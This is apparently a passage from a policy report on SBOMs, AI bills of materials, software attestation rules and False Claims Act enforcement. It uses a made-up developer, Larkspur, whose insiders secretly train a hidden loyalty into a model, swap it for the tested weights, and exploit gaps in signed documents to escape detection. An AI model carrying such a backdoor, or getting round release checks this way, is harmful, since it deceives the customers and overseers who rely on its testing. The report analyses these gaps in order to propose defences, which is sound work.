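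Some laws require ordinary SBOMs. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports, for example, that makers of medical devices covered by a 2023 American cybersecurity law must submit an SBOM before they can sell them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires SBOMs. For internet-connected cars, American regulators proposed that companies file an SBOM or its hardware equivalent each year, but after objections about sensitive information they required only a certification, with supporting documents available on request.

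In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the G7 list sets no real minimum because developers can omit anything from it. They add that elements such as security controls are so open-ended that two companies' answers could be impossible to compare. (They count 48 fields, but the published lists have 50.) They propose a shorter list that companies could fill in consistently today and that still includes a hash or equivalent for every model and dataset.

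Their memo also notes that many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so even with better definitions, these entries will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want the fields kept anyway, with each gap marked, hoping that customers will press for answers. They acknowledge that even a full AI BOM lists only what a system is made of, not how it behaves.

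### Approvals and test results

To investigate a suspicious release, one would want to know who approved it and whether the approved weights were the ones that evaluators tested. None of the 50 G7 elements records who approved a release, and none ties an evaluation result to a particular hash. Four come fairly close:

- **SBOM author and signature.** These identify the organisation that made the document. The person who ran the tool may have had no part in approving the model.
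- **Model timestamp.** This is the date of the model's latest update, though a developer may use the official release date instead. There is no name beside it.
- **Security metrics.** These are results from security tests, such as how well the model resists manipulation. The element has no place for the tester's name or the hash of the weights they tested.
- **Model external references.** These are links to documents such as a system card, a developer's published account of a model and its testing. A developer could name the approver and the tested hash there, but the signature on the AI BOM covers only the link, and somebody could edit the linked page later.

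A developer who lists a model hash and a test score in the same signed document has not stated that the score came from testing that model, though readers will naturally assume it did. Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list has the same gap, since it treats evaluation reports as supporting documents. The G7 agencies allow additional elements, so a buyer could ask for an approver's name and the hash of the tested model, or a developer could put both in a release attestation.

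### How accurate the lists are

Recent research casts doubt on CISA's confidence in the accuracy of SBOM data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 software projects in October 2024 and again a year later with newer versions of the tools, producing 55,444 SBOMs. The tools' package lists for the same project agreed only about 8% to 13% of the time, depending on the programming language. Fewer than 20% of package licences were correct. The newer versions often produced different results from the older ones, but the main problems remained.

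Agreement between tools measures accuracy only indirectly, because when tools disagree, one of them could still be right. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) checked four tools against the components that projects really had. The researchers started with 10,000 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of the SBOMs GitHub generated for these projects met the 2021 minimum in full, because the supplier's name was missing. For a random sample of 600 projects, 200 in each of three programming languages, the researchers identified the real components using the languages' own tools and files.

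For each tool, the table gives recall, the share of real components that the tool found, and precision, the share of the components it listed that were real.

| Tool | Python: recall / precision | Java: recall / precision | JavaScript: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57% / 34% | 38% / 47% | 87% / 88% |
| Microsoft | 66% / 44% | 98% / 79% | 80% / 88% |
| Trivy | 32% / 20% | 55% / 56% | 27% / 65% |
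| Syft | 34% / 13% | 37% / 56% | 40% / 64% |

Microsoft's tool found nearly everything in Java projects, but every tool did poorly on Python, the main language of AI research. Part of the problem is missing information in the projects themselves. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined almost 9,600 Python components that GitHub's SBOMs listed without a version number and found that in 62% of cases the programmers had never specified one.

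These studies used free tools on open-source projects. A company that generates an SBOM during its own build has full access to everything that goes into the software, so it should be able to do better. The Department of Commerce recommended getting SBOMs from the build for that reason.

Two literature reviews suggest that the poor results are typical. Most of the studies covered in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) report accuracy problems. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) also covers deliberate manipulation. Some tools build their lists from a project's description files, and an attacker may be able to write a file that the tool misreads, which makes the list false.

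Research on AI BOMs is newer and has mostly measured whether the fields are filled in. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public library of downloadable models. They used an open-source tool to generate an AI BOM for each model from its public page, then rated its completeness out of 100 with the tool's own scoring system. The average was 54, and no model scored above 69.

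| Information | Share of AI BOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Basic required fields | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Nearly every AI BOM had a description of the model, but only 211 of those descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. A completeness score can therefore make a document look better than it is. The zero for training may be partly due to the tool, since Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method can affect which fields appear. They did not check whether the entries were true.

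Frontier developers have far better records of their own models than a tool can gather from a public web page. But they have commercial reasons to leave fields blank, so their AI BOMs might be no fuller than the tool's.

Software can also help write the entries. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that drafts AI BOMs from a project's code and documentation, partly with a language model. Its developers tried it on eight small projects and rated 91% of the 124 resulting entries perfect or good, though the language model occasionally made things up.

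These gaps and errors help an insider, because if most bills of materials have missing datasets and vague descriptions, one more missing dataset won't make anybody suspicious.

### An AI BOM before and after a swap

In a made-up example, a developer called Larkspur is about to publish the weights of a model, Heron 2, when an insider replaces the model.

On Monday, Larkspur's evaluators test a checkpoint, and the release software generates an AI BOM for it. On Tuesday night, an engineer with access to the release folder trains the checkpoint further on a few thousand examples meant to give it a hidden loyalty, and overwrites the tested file with the result. On Wednesday, the software packages the release and, as always, generates the AI BOM again. Larkspur signs and publishes Wednesday's AI BOM and keeps Monday's on an internal server.

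| Element | Monday's document | Wednesday's document |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Larkspur | Same |
| SBOM timestamp | Monday, 10:00 | **Wednesday, 16:00** |
| SBOM generation context | After build | Same |
| SBOM author signature | Valid for Monday's document | **Valid for Wednesday's document** |
| Model name and version | Heron 2, version 2.0 | Same |
| Model timestamp | Friday (official release date) | Same |
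| Model description | General assistant, fine-tuned from Heron 2 Base | Same |
| Model hash value | 7c1e…a904 | **d35b…06f2** |
| Model properties | Transformer, 400 billion parameters | Same |
| Model training properties | Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback | Same |
| Dataset provenance | Web pages, licensed books, conversations written by contractors | Same |
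| Dataset hash | 19fa…77c0 | Same |
| Security controls | Role-based access, input and output filters | Same |
| Security metrics | Resisted 94% of attacks in a robustness test | Same |

Only the timestamp, the signature and the model hash change. All three would also change if Larkspur had fixed a harmless bug on Tuesday, and CISA expects a new SBOM with every build. The hashes look like random characters, so nobody can tell from them which file is legitimate.

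The other entries stay the same, but only some are still accurate. Further training doesn't change the number of parameters or the parent model. The training properties are still correct because the engineer's session was also supervised fine-tuning. The software copied the dataset entries and the security score from Monday's records, so the dataset entries leave out the engineer's examples, and the score belongs to weights that Larkspur is not releasing.

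A customer who sees only Wednesday's document has no reason to doubt it. The hash of the downloaded weights matches the listed hash, d35b…06f2, because the software computed the listed hash from the altered file. Larkspur's signature is also valid. SolarWinds' customers were in much the same position when they checked the signature on an Orion update.

Monday's document would reveal the swap because it lists a different hash for the same version of the same model. This works only if someone kept a copy where the engineer couldn't overwrite it and then compares the two documents. The mismatch would show that the file changed after testing, but only further investigation would show why.

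An AI BOM generated during training would help in a similar way. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed record while the model trains, with hashes and details of the datasets. If Larkspur had used it for the approved training, the record would not include Tuesday's session, and the hash in it would not match the released file.

Larkspur could also add one element to the G7 list, the hash of the weights that the evaluators tested. Wednesday's document would then show 7c1e…a904 beside the security score and d35b…06f2 as the hash of the model, and any reader could see the mismatch without Monday's copy. To hide the swap, the engineer would also have to falsify the evaluation record or get the altered model through the tests. A group that controlled both testing and packaging could enter the new hash in both places.

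Honest releases would often have two different hashes too, because the model is converted before deployment. The AI BOM would therefore also need a signed record of the conversion, detailed enough for someone else to repeat it and get the same file.

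## The case that the rules only record what companies already do

Signed forms and bills of materials both depend on a company's own account of its work. A company that already develops software securely can write that account without changing anything, and others can often find wording loose enough to fit. On one view of the federal rules, suppliers only described what they were already doing, agencies filed the descriptions, and nobody built software any differently. If so, copying the rules for AI would leave an insider at a frontier developer about as free as before.

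### The Trump administration's reasons

This view has had official backing since January 2026, when OMB memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the signing requirement. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that the old policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". A security team that spends time on forms has less time to fix flaws. Vought also complained that the policy had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks and that it ignored insecure hardware. The memorandum contains no data on any of these points.

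Much of the reasoning dates from June 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025). The order deletes two subsections on software attestations from Biden's last cybersecurity order without explaining why. Officials explained the change in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), criticising "compliance checklists" and the micromanagement of technical decisions that they said agencies could make better themselves.

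The deleted text would have required CISA to check centrally that suppliers' forms were complete and to tell suppliers and agencies about any deficiencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) reports that many of the Biden order's measures never started. OMB correctly called the process unproven in January 2026, but the administration had itself cancelled one of the few steps that would have produced evidence.

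Trump didn't object to the practices themselves. His June order told NIST to update the SSDF and work with companies on guidance for applying it. That fits the view that secure development is worthwhile but a signature adds little to it.

Some officials who dealt with suppliers also had doubts about attestation. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, summarised a meeting of 12 participants from six federal agencies, whose names they withheld. Participants compared attestation to inspecting a kitchen, since a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. Agencies had resorted to checking software with their own resources, and one participant described asking suppliers for source code, then testing it and using it to produce an SBOM. The kitchen comparison applies equally well to AI, since a developer that follows good practices can still release a model with a hidden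 loyalty.

### SAFECode's different complaint

SAFECode, an association of software companies that promotes secure development, responded to OMB's announcement with nearly the opposite criticism. Its main concern had been that the form covered only part of the SSDF, and it had not found signing especially burdensome. It argued that any company with a mature software-security programme will almost certainly meet the SSDF already and will produce records that show this in its normal work. The form asked such a company only to state that it followed the selected practices, not to write a document describing its process.

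This is better support for the view that the rules only record existing practice than anything in OMB's memorandum. If a capable company could sign without doing new work, the form can't have changed that company much. But the same reasoning counts against OMB's complaint about burden, because a form that requires nothing new takes little effort to sign. Both of OMB's criticisms could hold only if the burden came from paperwork rather than security work, and SAFECode considered the paperwork light.

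The government's own cost estimates are not much help. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), a notice published that April, asked for comments on the draft form. Most of the estimated time, three hours of an analyst's work, came from a different form, about telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment. Officials also counted no cost for producing SBOMs and other supporting evidence, because they assumed suppliers would already have them "readily available". The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Final Comments on Self Attestation* (2023), a submission from a contractors' group, asked CISA to revise the figure to reflect the burden accurately.

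CISA estimated the total cost at about $13.3 million for 16,688 software producers, or roughly $800 each, in a second notice under the same title in November 2023. Even several times that amount would be small for a company with government contracts.

The burden probably fell unevenly. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 companies. One of them had tried to attest for a build system that had been running for more than 30 years, and called gathering the documents a nightmare. The tools didn't support the system's software, and when the company found one that did, the company's own modifications got in the way. A large company with an excellent security programme can still own products like this, often because it bought the firm that made them.

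Withdrawing the common form may even raise costs. SAFECode's members could use one attestation across the whole government, but if each agency set its own requirements, they would have to analyse and respond to each set. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers expect more agency-specific forms, and note that some agencies had already begun modifying CISA's version.

SAFECode also valued the form because it gave agencies a consistent baseline without requiring their scarce software experts to write their own requirements. Patrick Münch, co-founder of the security company Mondoo, made a similar point in Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026). He called the withdrawal a "step backward" because the policy had used federal purchasing power to set minimum expectations. Such minimums matter most for companies that fall below them,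 and SAFECode's argument about mature firms doesn't cover those companies.

### Whether suppliers changed their practices

Nobody appears to have measured suppliers' development practices before and after the form. The evidence from 2021 to 2026 consists of audits of the government, forecasts, surveys about SBOMs and the impressions of people in the industry.

**Official audits.** In April 2024 GAO found that agencies had completed 16 of the 17 requirements it examined in the software supply-chain section of Biden's 2021 order. The exception was a list of critical software categories, which CISA had not issued because it doubted the quality of its data. All 17 were tasks for the government, such as publishing guidance. GAO published its findings only five weeks after CISA released the form, too early to see any effect on suppliers. Agency security chiefs told GAO that the tension between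 compliance and resilience was a general difficulty. This mildly supports OMB's concern, but only six chiefs took part. No inspector general, the official who audits an agency from within, appears to have published a review of the attestations.

Suppliers could upload their attestation forms to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, which the government's data catalogue lists as non-public. CISA does not appear to have published how many forms it received, or how many suppliers admitted to missing a practice.

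In its November 2023 notice, CISA expected 14,105 of the 16,688 producers, about 85%, to prepare a plan of action and milestones for practices they couldn't attest to. If that was roughly right, most suppliers were not already doing everything on the form, which counts against the view that the rules only record existing practice. But CISA didn't explain the figure in the notice, and an agency may prefer to guess high when estimating paperwork.

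Surveys mostly measure the use of software bills of materials (SBOMs). TechTarget's *CISA software supply chain security form omits SBOMs* (2024) describes two surveys from 2023. In one, 22% of 368 IT professionals in North America said they were generating SBOMs. In the other, 58% of 311 organisations were using SBOMs, piloting them or expanding their use. The second question is much broader, so the results may be compatible, but neither gives a firm baseline for measuring later change.

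Later surveys do find growth. Black Duck (2026), which sells software-security tools, reported that nearly 30% more organisations were producing SBOMs than before, and that automated checks on infrastructure security had risen by over 50%. On its summary page for the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the company attributes the growth in SBOMs to the American attestation requirements, which is surprising because the attestation form never required an SBOM. In its press release, the company also credits the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which does require one.

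The European explanation has other support. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations at the end of 2025 and concluded in *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) that the Act was speeding up SBOM adoption, with companies investing in automation and bringing their schedules forward. So a binding law can change what companies do, but it doesn't follow that the American form did. SBOMs are a poor test in any case, because a sceptic would also expect companies to produce new records, and a company that does so may still be building its software as before.

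Lin and colleagues report that industry practitioners who met in March 2025 disagreed about the form. Many thought that companies were doing just enough to comply. One participant explained that a company could avoid signing for an older product by not raising its version number, a trick that others seemed to know. Others objected that the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" gave the signer too much leeway.

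But some participants thought the form had done more than a checklist could, because asking for the chief executive's signature brought security to the attention of the people who set budgets. Participants also reported that executive orders were prompting companies to change, since executives understood the consequences of not meeting the requirements. The group was too small and anonymous to show how common either experience was. Still, their accounts show that the form affected companies differently, so it is hard to claim that it only recorded existing practice at every supplier.

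Government participants at the July 2025 meeting said that when they asked for SBOMs, some vendors refused or sent partial ones, arguing that agencies couldn't insist without a direct government mandate. Those vendors evidently expected a mandate to change their behaviour.

### The argument applied to a frontier developer

A frontier developer has money and skilled security staff, so it seems to be the kind of company SAFECode had in mind. It would probably have little trouble signing the existing form for its ordinary software, but more trouble signing one for its models. Programmers have spent decades working out how to protect source code, but NIST published its AI profile only in 2024, and some of its measures, such as requiring several people to approve an action, could slow research down. A company might have a mature security programme for its code and still be improvising how it protects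 its weights. The surveys above concern ordinary software, so they don't show how many frontier developers already follow such practices for their models.

The recording view is stronger on the question of who writes the description, because the people who know best how a company approved a model are often the people who approved it. Suppose that at Larkspur, the made-up developer whose engineer swapped a model before release, the threat now comes from the head of release and two close colleagues, who run the final evaluations and hold the signing keys. A new rule requires Larkspur to sign a release attestation, and the job of drafting it naturally goes to them. They write that authorised staff review the test results and approve every model before release.

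Complying with the rule takes the three people only an afternoon, and the sentence they write is true that day. It is still true a month later, when they train a hidden loyalty into the next model, look over the test results and approve it.

A rule with fixed wording is more likely to change what a company does. Suppose the government required Larkspur to state that two people from different departments approve each release, and that one of them compares the hash of the released weights with the hash of the weights that evaluators tested. If Larkspur doesn't do this, it would have to start or tell the buyer that it doesn't. A baseline can therefore raise standards at companies that lag behind, and these may include a company that leads the field in training models but lags in how it approves them.

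Even if Larkspur already had two approvers, writing the practice down could matter later. If the signature also covered future versions, as it does on the federal form, a head of release who wanted to drop the second approver would have to get the company to announce the change or let its signed statement become untrue. Without the rule, the head of release could end the practice with a short message to the team.

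The written standard would also help staff who noticed something wrong. If a manager asks an engineer to deploy without the second approval because the team is in a hurry, the engineer may have no proof of bad intent, since hurrying is normal at a company racing its competitors. But the engineer can answer that the company has signed a statement promising two approvals. That is easier than accusing the manager of sabotage, and it gives the legal department a reason to take the engineer's side.

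These benefits depend heavily on the type of insider. The second approval provides most of the protection against a lone employee, and the statement about it adds little. The statement does more to deter a group that controls release, provided that the second approver is outside the group and other staff know what the company promised. Leaders can keep the statement, ignore the practice and choose a second approver who won't ask questions. The statement would deter them only if breaking it carried legal penalties or someone outside the company could find out that they had.

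### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

CISA's database could help show whether the rules changed what companies do. The plans of action that suppliers filed would list the practices each company lacked and the dates by which it meant to adopt them. If few suppliers filed plans, or if most closed the gaps by rewriting their documentation, the form would appear only to record what companies already did. If thousands of them separated their build systems or introduced multi-factor authentication for the first time, the form did more than that. Biden's 2021 order also required OMB to report quarterly on the extensions and waivers it granted. GAO counted that requirement as fully implemented, and the reports should show which suppliers needed more time.

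A comparison between companies would be stronger evidence. Researchers could compare when software firms that sell to the government and similar firms that don't adopted particular practices. Faster improvement among federal suppliers between 2022 and 2025 would be hard to explain if the form made no difference. They would need to examine the practices directly, because counting attestations or SBOMs would only confirm that companies had produced documents.

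OMB's withdrawal offers another test, since some agencies may keep requiring the form while others drop it. If suppliers to the agencies that drop it let their practices lapse, the requirement was sustaining those practices. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because the companies may never have needed the requirement, or it may have started habits that they now keep up without it.

For a frontier developer, the useful evidence would come from its release records. An investigator could compare the approval procedure before and after a rule took effect, and look for releases that staff delayed or stopped because the company had not done what its statement promised. The investigator could also check a few past releases against the statement, step by step. Someone outside the release team would have to choose these releases, because the team could pick only those that had followed the procedure.

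## The case that signing a false statement carries a price

A form that asks for no new work can still change companies' behaviour if the government punishes them for filling it in falsely. On this view, the chief executive's signature matters more than the four clauses above it, because once the description of the company's practices is signed, a prosecutor or one of the company's own staff can bring a case if it is false.

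### Two laws behind the signature

The attestation form names one of these laws, section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 1001 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to lie wilfully to the federal government about something that matters to its decisions. Prosecutors have to prove that the signer knew the statement was false, and the words "to the best of my knowledge" make that harder.

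The form doesn't mention the False Claims Act, a civil law with a wider reach. The Act covers anyone who knowingly sends the government a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. An invoice is a claim, so a supplier that signed a false attestation and then billed an agency could be liable. Lawyers at Miller & Chevalier linked the Act to the form in the week CISA published it.

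The U.S. Code's *False claims* says that people act knowingly if they know that information is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove that they meant to defraud anyone. A chief executive who signs without asking questions might therefore avoid liability under section 1001 but still be liable under this statute.

A false statement counts only if it is material, meaning that it could influence whether the government pays. While the government-wide rule was in force, materiality looked easy to show, because agencies could normally use software only after receiving a signed form. But a supplier could have argued that agencies also sought extensions and waivers, so they were willing to buy software without the practices the form covered. Now that each agency decides for itself, much depends on whether the particular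 contract requires the form.

A company that violates the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and before any case has begun, and cooperates fully. The loss is hard to measure when the software works. An agency that paid for secure software and received insecure software has lost something, but nobody publishes a price for the difference.

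Any private person who knows of a false claim can sue in the government's name. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case, so an employer doesn't immediately learn that an employee has sued. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

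### The enforcement record

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in the year to September 2025, and the government opened 401 investigations. Most of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments came from health care. Cybersecurity cases brought in just over $52 million, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was three times the previous year's figure but less than 1% of the total.

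The government settled seven cybersecurity cases in 2025, as Chopra (2026), in *CMMC Affirmation Trap*, counts them. These five settlements from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of what companies allegedly did and how the government found out:

- **Raytheon and Nightwing** agreed to pay $8.4 million in May 2025. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* describes allegations that Raytheon had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts. Raytheon's former director of engineering brought the suit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025).
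- **Illumina**, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay about $9.8 million in 2025 after a whistleblower's suit. The government alleged that Illumina had sold it products with known, unfixed flaws and incomplete security reviews, according to Frier Levitt's *DOJ Expands False Claims Act Enforcement to Cybersecurity in 2025*.
- **Aero Turbine**, a defence contractor, and its private equity owner agreed to pay $1.75 million in 2025 over missing security controls. They had reported themselves, and the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* gives them credit for cooperating.
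- **LOGZONE**, a Navy contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026. Government assessors had scored its security at -170 on a scale from -203 to 110, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* mentions no whistleblower.
- **Honeywell Aerospace** agreed to pay $2.04 million in August 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it had billed for work under a defence contract for nearly four years while two of its networks fell short of the required standard. The Independent Tribune, a local newspaper, identifies the whistleblower as a former employee.

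In most of these cases, the company allegedly made a false claim by requesting payment under a contract whose security terms it had not met. Hogan Lovells observes that the Justice Department bases its cases on these contracts and doesn't need a data breach to bring them. A contract term can therefore create liability without a separate attestation. A signed attestation adds a specific statement to check against the facts and the name of a person who should have known them.

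No published settlement appears to be based on the attestation form itself. The Illumina settlement comes closest because it concerned the security of a product, not just the company's own networks. Crowell & Moring's *Hardening Software Security* calls it the first settlement since 2019 based on software vulnerabilities.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that the form was unenforceable. CISA released it only in March 2024, after the conduct in the Honeywell case had ended, and these suits are slow. The whistleblower in that case filed in March 2022 and waited more than four years for a settlement. There may already be a sealed suit over the form. But agencies no longer have to collect the form, so there will probably be fewer new signatures to sue over.

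Defence contractors must still sign a similar statement every year, affirming their compliance with the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which took effect in November 2025. Chopra warns that each affirmation creates a new risk under the False Claims Act.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds published a "Security Statement" on its website long before CISA designed its attestation form. The statement covered passwords, access controls, secure development and the use of a NIST framework, which is much of what suppliers later had to attest to. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a security chief.

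When it announced the charges, the SEC (2023) contrasted the company's public claims with its internal documents. An engineer had warned in a 2018 presentation that the remote-access system was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything without SolarWinds noticing in time. Brown wrote in 2019 slides that access to critical systems was inappropriate. The SEC also accused the company of giving investors only generic warnings about risk, describing the Sunburst attack incompletely in December 2020, and lacking proper internal controls.

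Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024, as Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, recount. He ruled that:

- the claims in press releases, blog posts and podcasts were "corporate puffery", too vague for a court to call false;
- the SEC was judging the company's first account of the attack with hindsight;
- the law on internal accounting controls concerns financial transactions and does not extend to the security of source code or networks;
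- two misclassified incidents did not show that the company's system for reporting problems to management had failed.

The judge let the SEC continue only with its claims about the Security Statement's passages on access controls and passwords, which were specific enough to compare with what the company did. The same distinction would matter for a release attestation. A court could check a developer's statement that "staff from two departments approved this release" against the facts, but could not easily find "we take safety extremely seriously" false.

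The rest of the case weakened as the evidence came in. By April 2025 the SEC had agreed, in a joint statement of facts, that SolarWinds had carried out practices described in the Security Statement, including role-based access, password rules and security testing. The SEC also faced a difficult trial. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown had not drafted the statement, and that SolarWinds had published it for customers nearly a year before the company had any public investors.

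The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it fell through. On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims, on the sole condition that the defendants give up any claims against the government over the lawsuit. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues connect it to the new administration's narrower enforcement priorities.

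No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. If it was largely true, as the SEC's concessions suggest, SolarWinds was like the clean kitchen in the federal officials' comparison, which can still produce dangerous food.

### What a lie might cost

Suppose Larkspur, the made-up AI developer, sells a federal agency access to its models for $50 million. It signs a release attestation saying that a second department checks every release, then skips the checks and saves $3 million over the life of the contract. A court might put the government's loss at $10 million because the checks were a fifth of what the agency was paying for. If the agency would not have bought access without the checks, the loss might be the full $50 million.

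The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the government's loss times the damages multiple. The statutory multiple is three, though Honeywell paid about 2.1 times the $972,628 that its settlement classed as restitution.

| Chance of getting caught | Settlement at 2.1 times a $10 million loss | Triple damages on a $10 million loss | Triple damages on a $50 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
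| 5% | $1.05 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 20% | $4.2 million | $6 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $10.5 million | $15 million | $75 million |

If Larkspur expects a settlement like Honeywell's and the smaller loss, doing the checks is cheaper than lying once the chance of getting caught passes about 14%. With triple damages on the whole contract, a 2% chance is enough. Companies that cooperate pay less. Aero Turbine and its owner, for example, paid about 1.5 times the damages, according to JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*.

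Larkspur also has future sales to protect. Honeywell's settlement leaves agencies free to suspend Honeywell or bar it from new contracts. If Larkspur would lose $200 million in later government business by getting caught, a 20% chance of getting caught would add $40 million to the expected cost of signing a false statement. Investors can also react faster than any court. SolarWinds' share price fell about 25% in the two days after it disclosed the Sunburst attack, nearly three years before the SEC sued.

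So a company that mainly wants to protect its revenue has good reason to tell the truth, unless it thinks the chance of getting caught is tiny. An insider who wants power calculates differently. Suppose one of Larkspur's leaders would value secret control over a widely used model at $10 billion. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be $200 billion to offset that benefit. Triple damages on the entire contract come to $150 million, and the company would normally pay them rather than the leader.

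The chance of getting caught is probably lower as well. Staff notice when nobody carries out a promised check, but they may see no sign of a hidden loyalty. An insider who expects to gain political power might also hope to influence whether the government enforces the law. Prison is a more serious threat because the insider can't shift a prison sentence onto shareholders, but prosecutors would first have to discover the scheme and prove who was behind it.

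### Who would be lying

If a lone engineer secretly swaps the weights after testing, Larkspur's chief executive might sign a false statement in good faith. The chief executive would not have made it knowingly unless they had ignored warning signs.

The engineer could still be liable, because the False Claims Act also covers a person who knowingly causes someone else to make a false statement. But anyone prepared to sabotage a model already risks dismissal and prosecution, so this adds little deterrence. Liability has more effect on the company once it discovers the swap, because the lower damages multiple for reporting within 30 days gives it a reason to tell the government promptly.

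Members of a group that controls a model's release could supply the false test results and approvals that an honest chief executive relies on. They would be the ones lying, and a pending criminal case suggests that prosecutors will pursue people below the chief executive. In December 2025, prosecutors charged Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at the consulting firm Accenture, over a cloud platform that the Army used. The GSA OIG, the inspector general's office at the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, reports allegations that Hillmer hid missing security controls from federal auditors in 2020 and 2021.

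Hillmer also allegedly told colleagues to disguise the system's condition during tests and demonstrations, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025). The charges are unproven. If true, they show that outside assessments, like signed statements, can be misleading, because assessors often depend on demonstrations by the people they are assessing.

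Company leaders who order a hidden change and sign a false statement about the release do so knowingly, so theirs is the clearest case in law. It may also be the hardest to bring, because leaders can word the statement so that it stays true, and they control most of the records that could prove a statement false. Honeywell's settlement expressly preserves the government's right to pursue individuals and bring criminal charges, but it requires payment only from the company.

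A law that federal officials must enforce offers less protection against an AI company's leaders if those officials are their allies or would benefit from the hidden loyalty themselves. Under the False Claims Act, the government can dismiss a whistleblower's suit over the whistleblower's objection, as long as the court offers a hearing first. The SEC's retreat from the SolarWinds case shows how much an enforcement action can depend on who is in office.

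### Reasons to investigate and a way to report

Supporters of liability can reply that it helps mostly before anyone lies. An executive who may be personally blamed for recklessness has a reason to ask how the company knows a statement is true. Larkspur's chief executive might ask the head of release to confirm in writing that the tested and released hashes match, and the head of release might ask an evaluator for the same confirmation. An honest evaluator who checked would find the lone engineer's swap. A group that controlled release would have to put its lies in writing, where someone outside the group might compare them with other records.

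This works only if executives ask specific questions. If everyone below the chief executive signs the same vague sentence, the company learns nothing new. Liability could even make matters worse. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports industry fears that the SEC's approach would discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses, since the SEC had used SolarWinds' frank internal presentations against the company. An investigator looking into a suspicious model would need such documents. But an executive who told staff to stop writing things down would give the government good evidence of deliberate ignorance.

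Colleagues can also expose a false statement, since an employee who suspects wrongdoing can take it to court secretly and may be paid for doing so. Honeywell's whistleblower received $375,823, about 18% of the settlement, and the company separately paid $350,000 towards legal costs. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, gives larger figures for two other cases, with $1.512 million going to Raytheon's former director of engineering and $851,000 to the head of security at a contractor called MORSE. Those sums may not tempt a senior researcher with valuable shares in a frontier developer, but they could support someone who expects to lose their job.

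Both of those people held senior positions that let them see how their companies' systems worked. The equivalent at Larkspur might be an evaluator who notices that the released weights don't match the tested ones, or an engineer whom a leader asks to run an unexplained training job. Each additional person a scheme needs is another potential whistleblower, so the threat of exposure is greater for a group or a leader who needs help than for an employee working alone.

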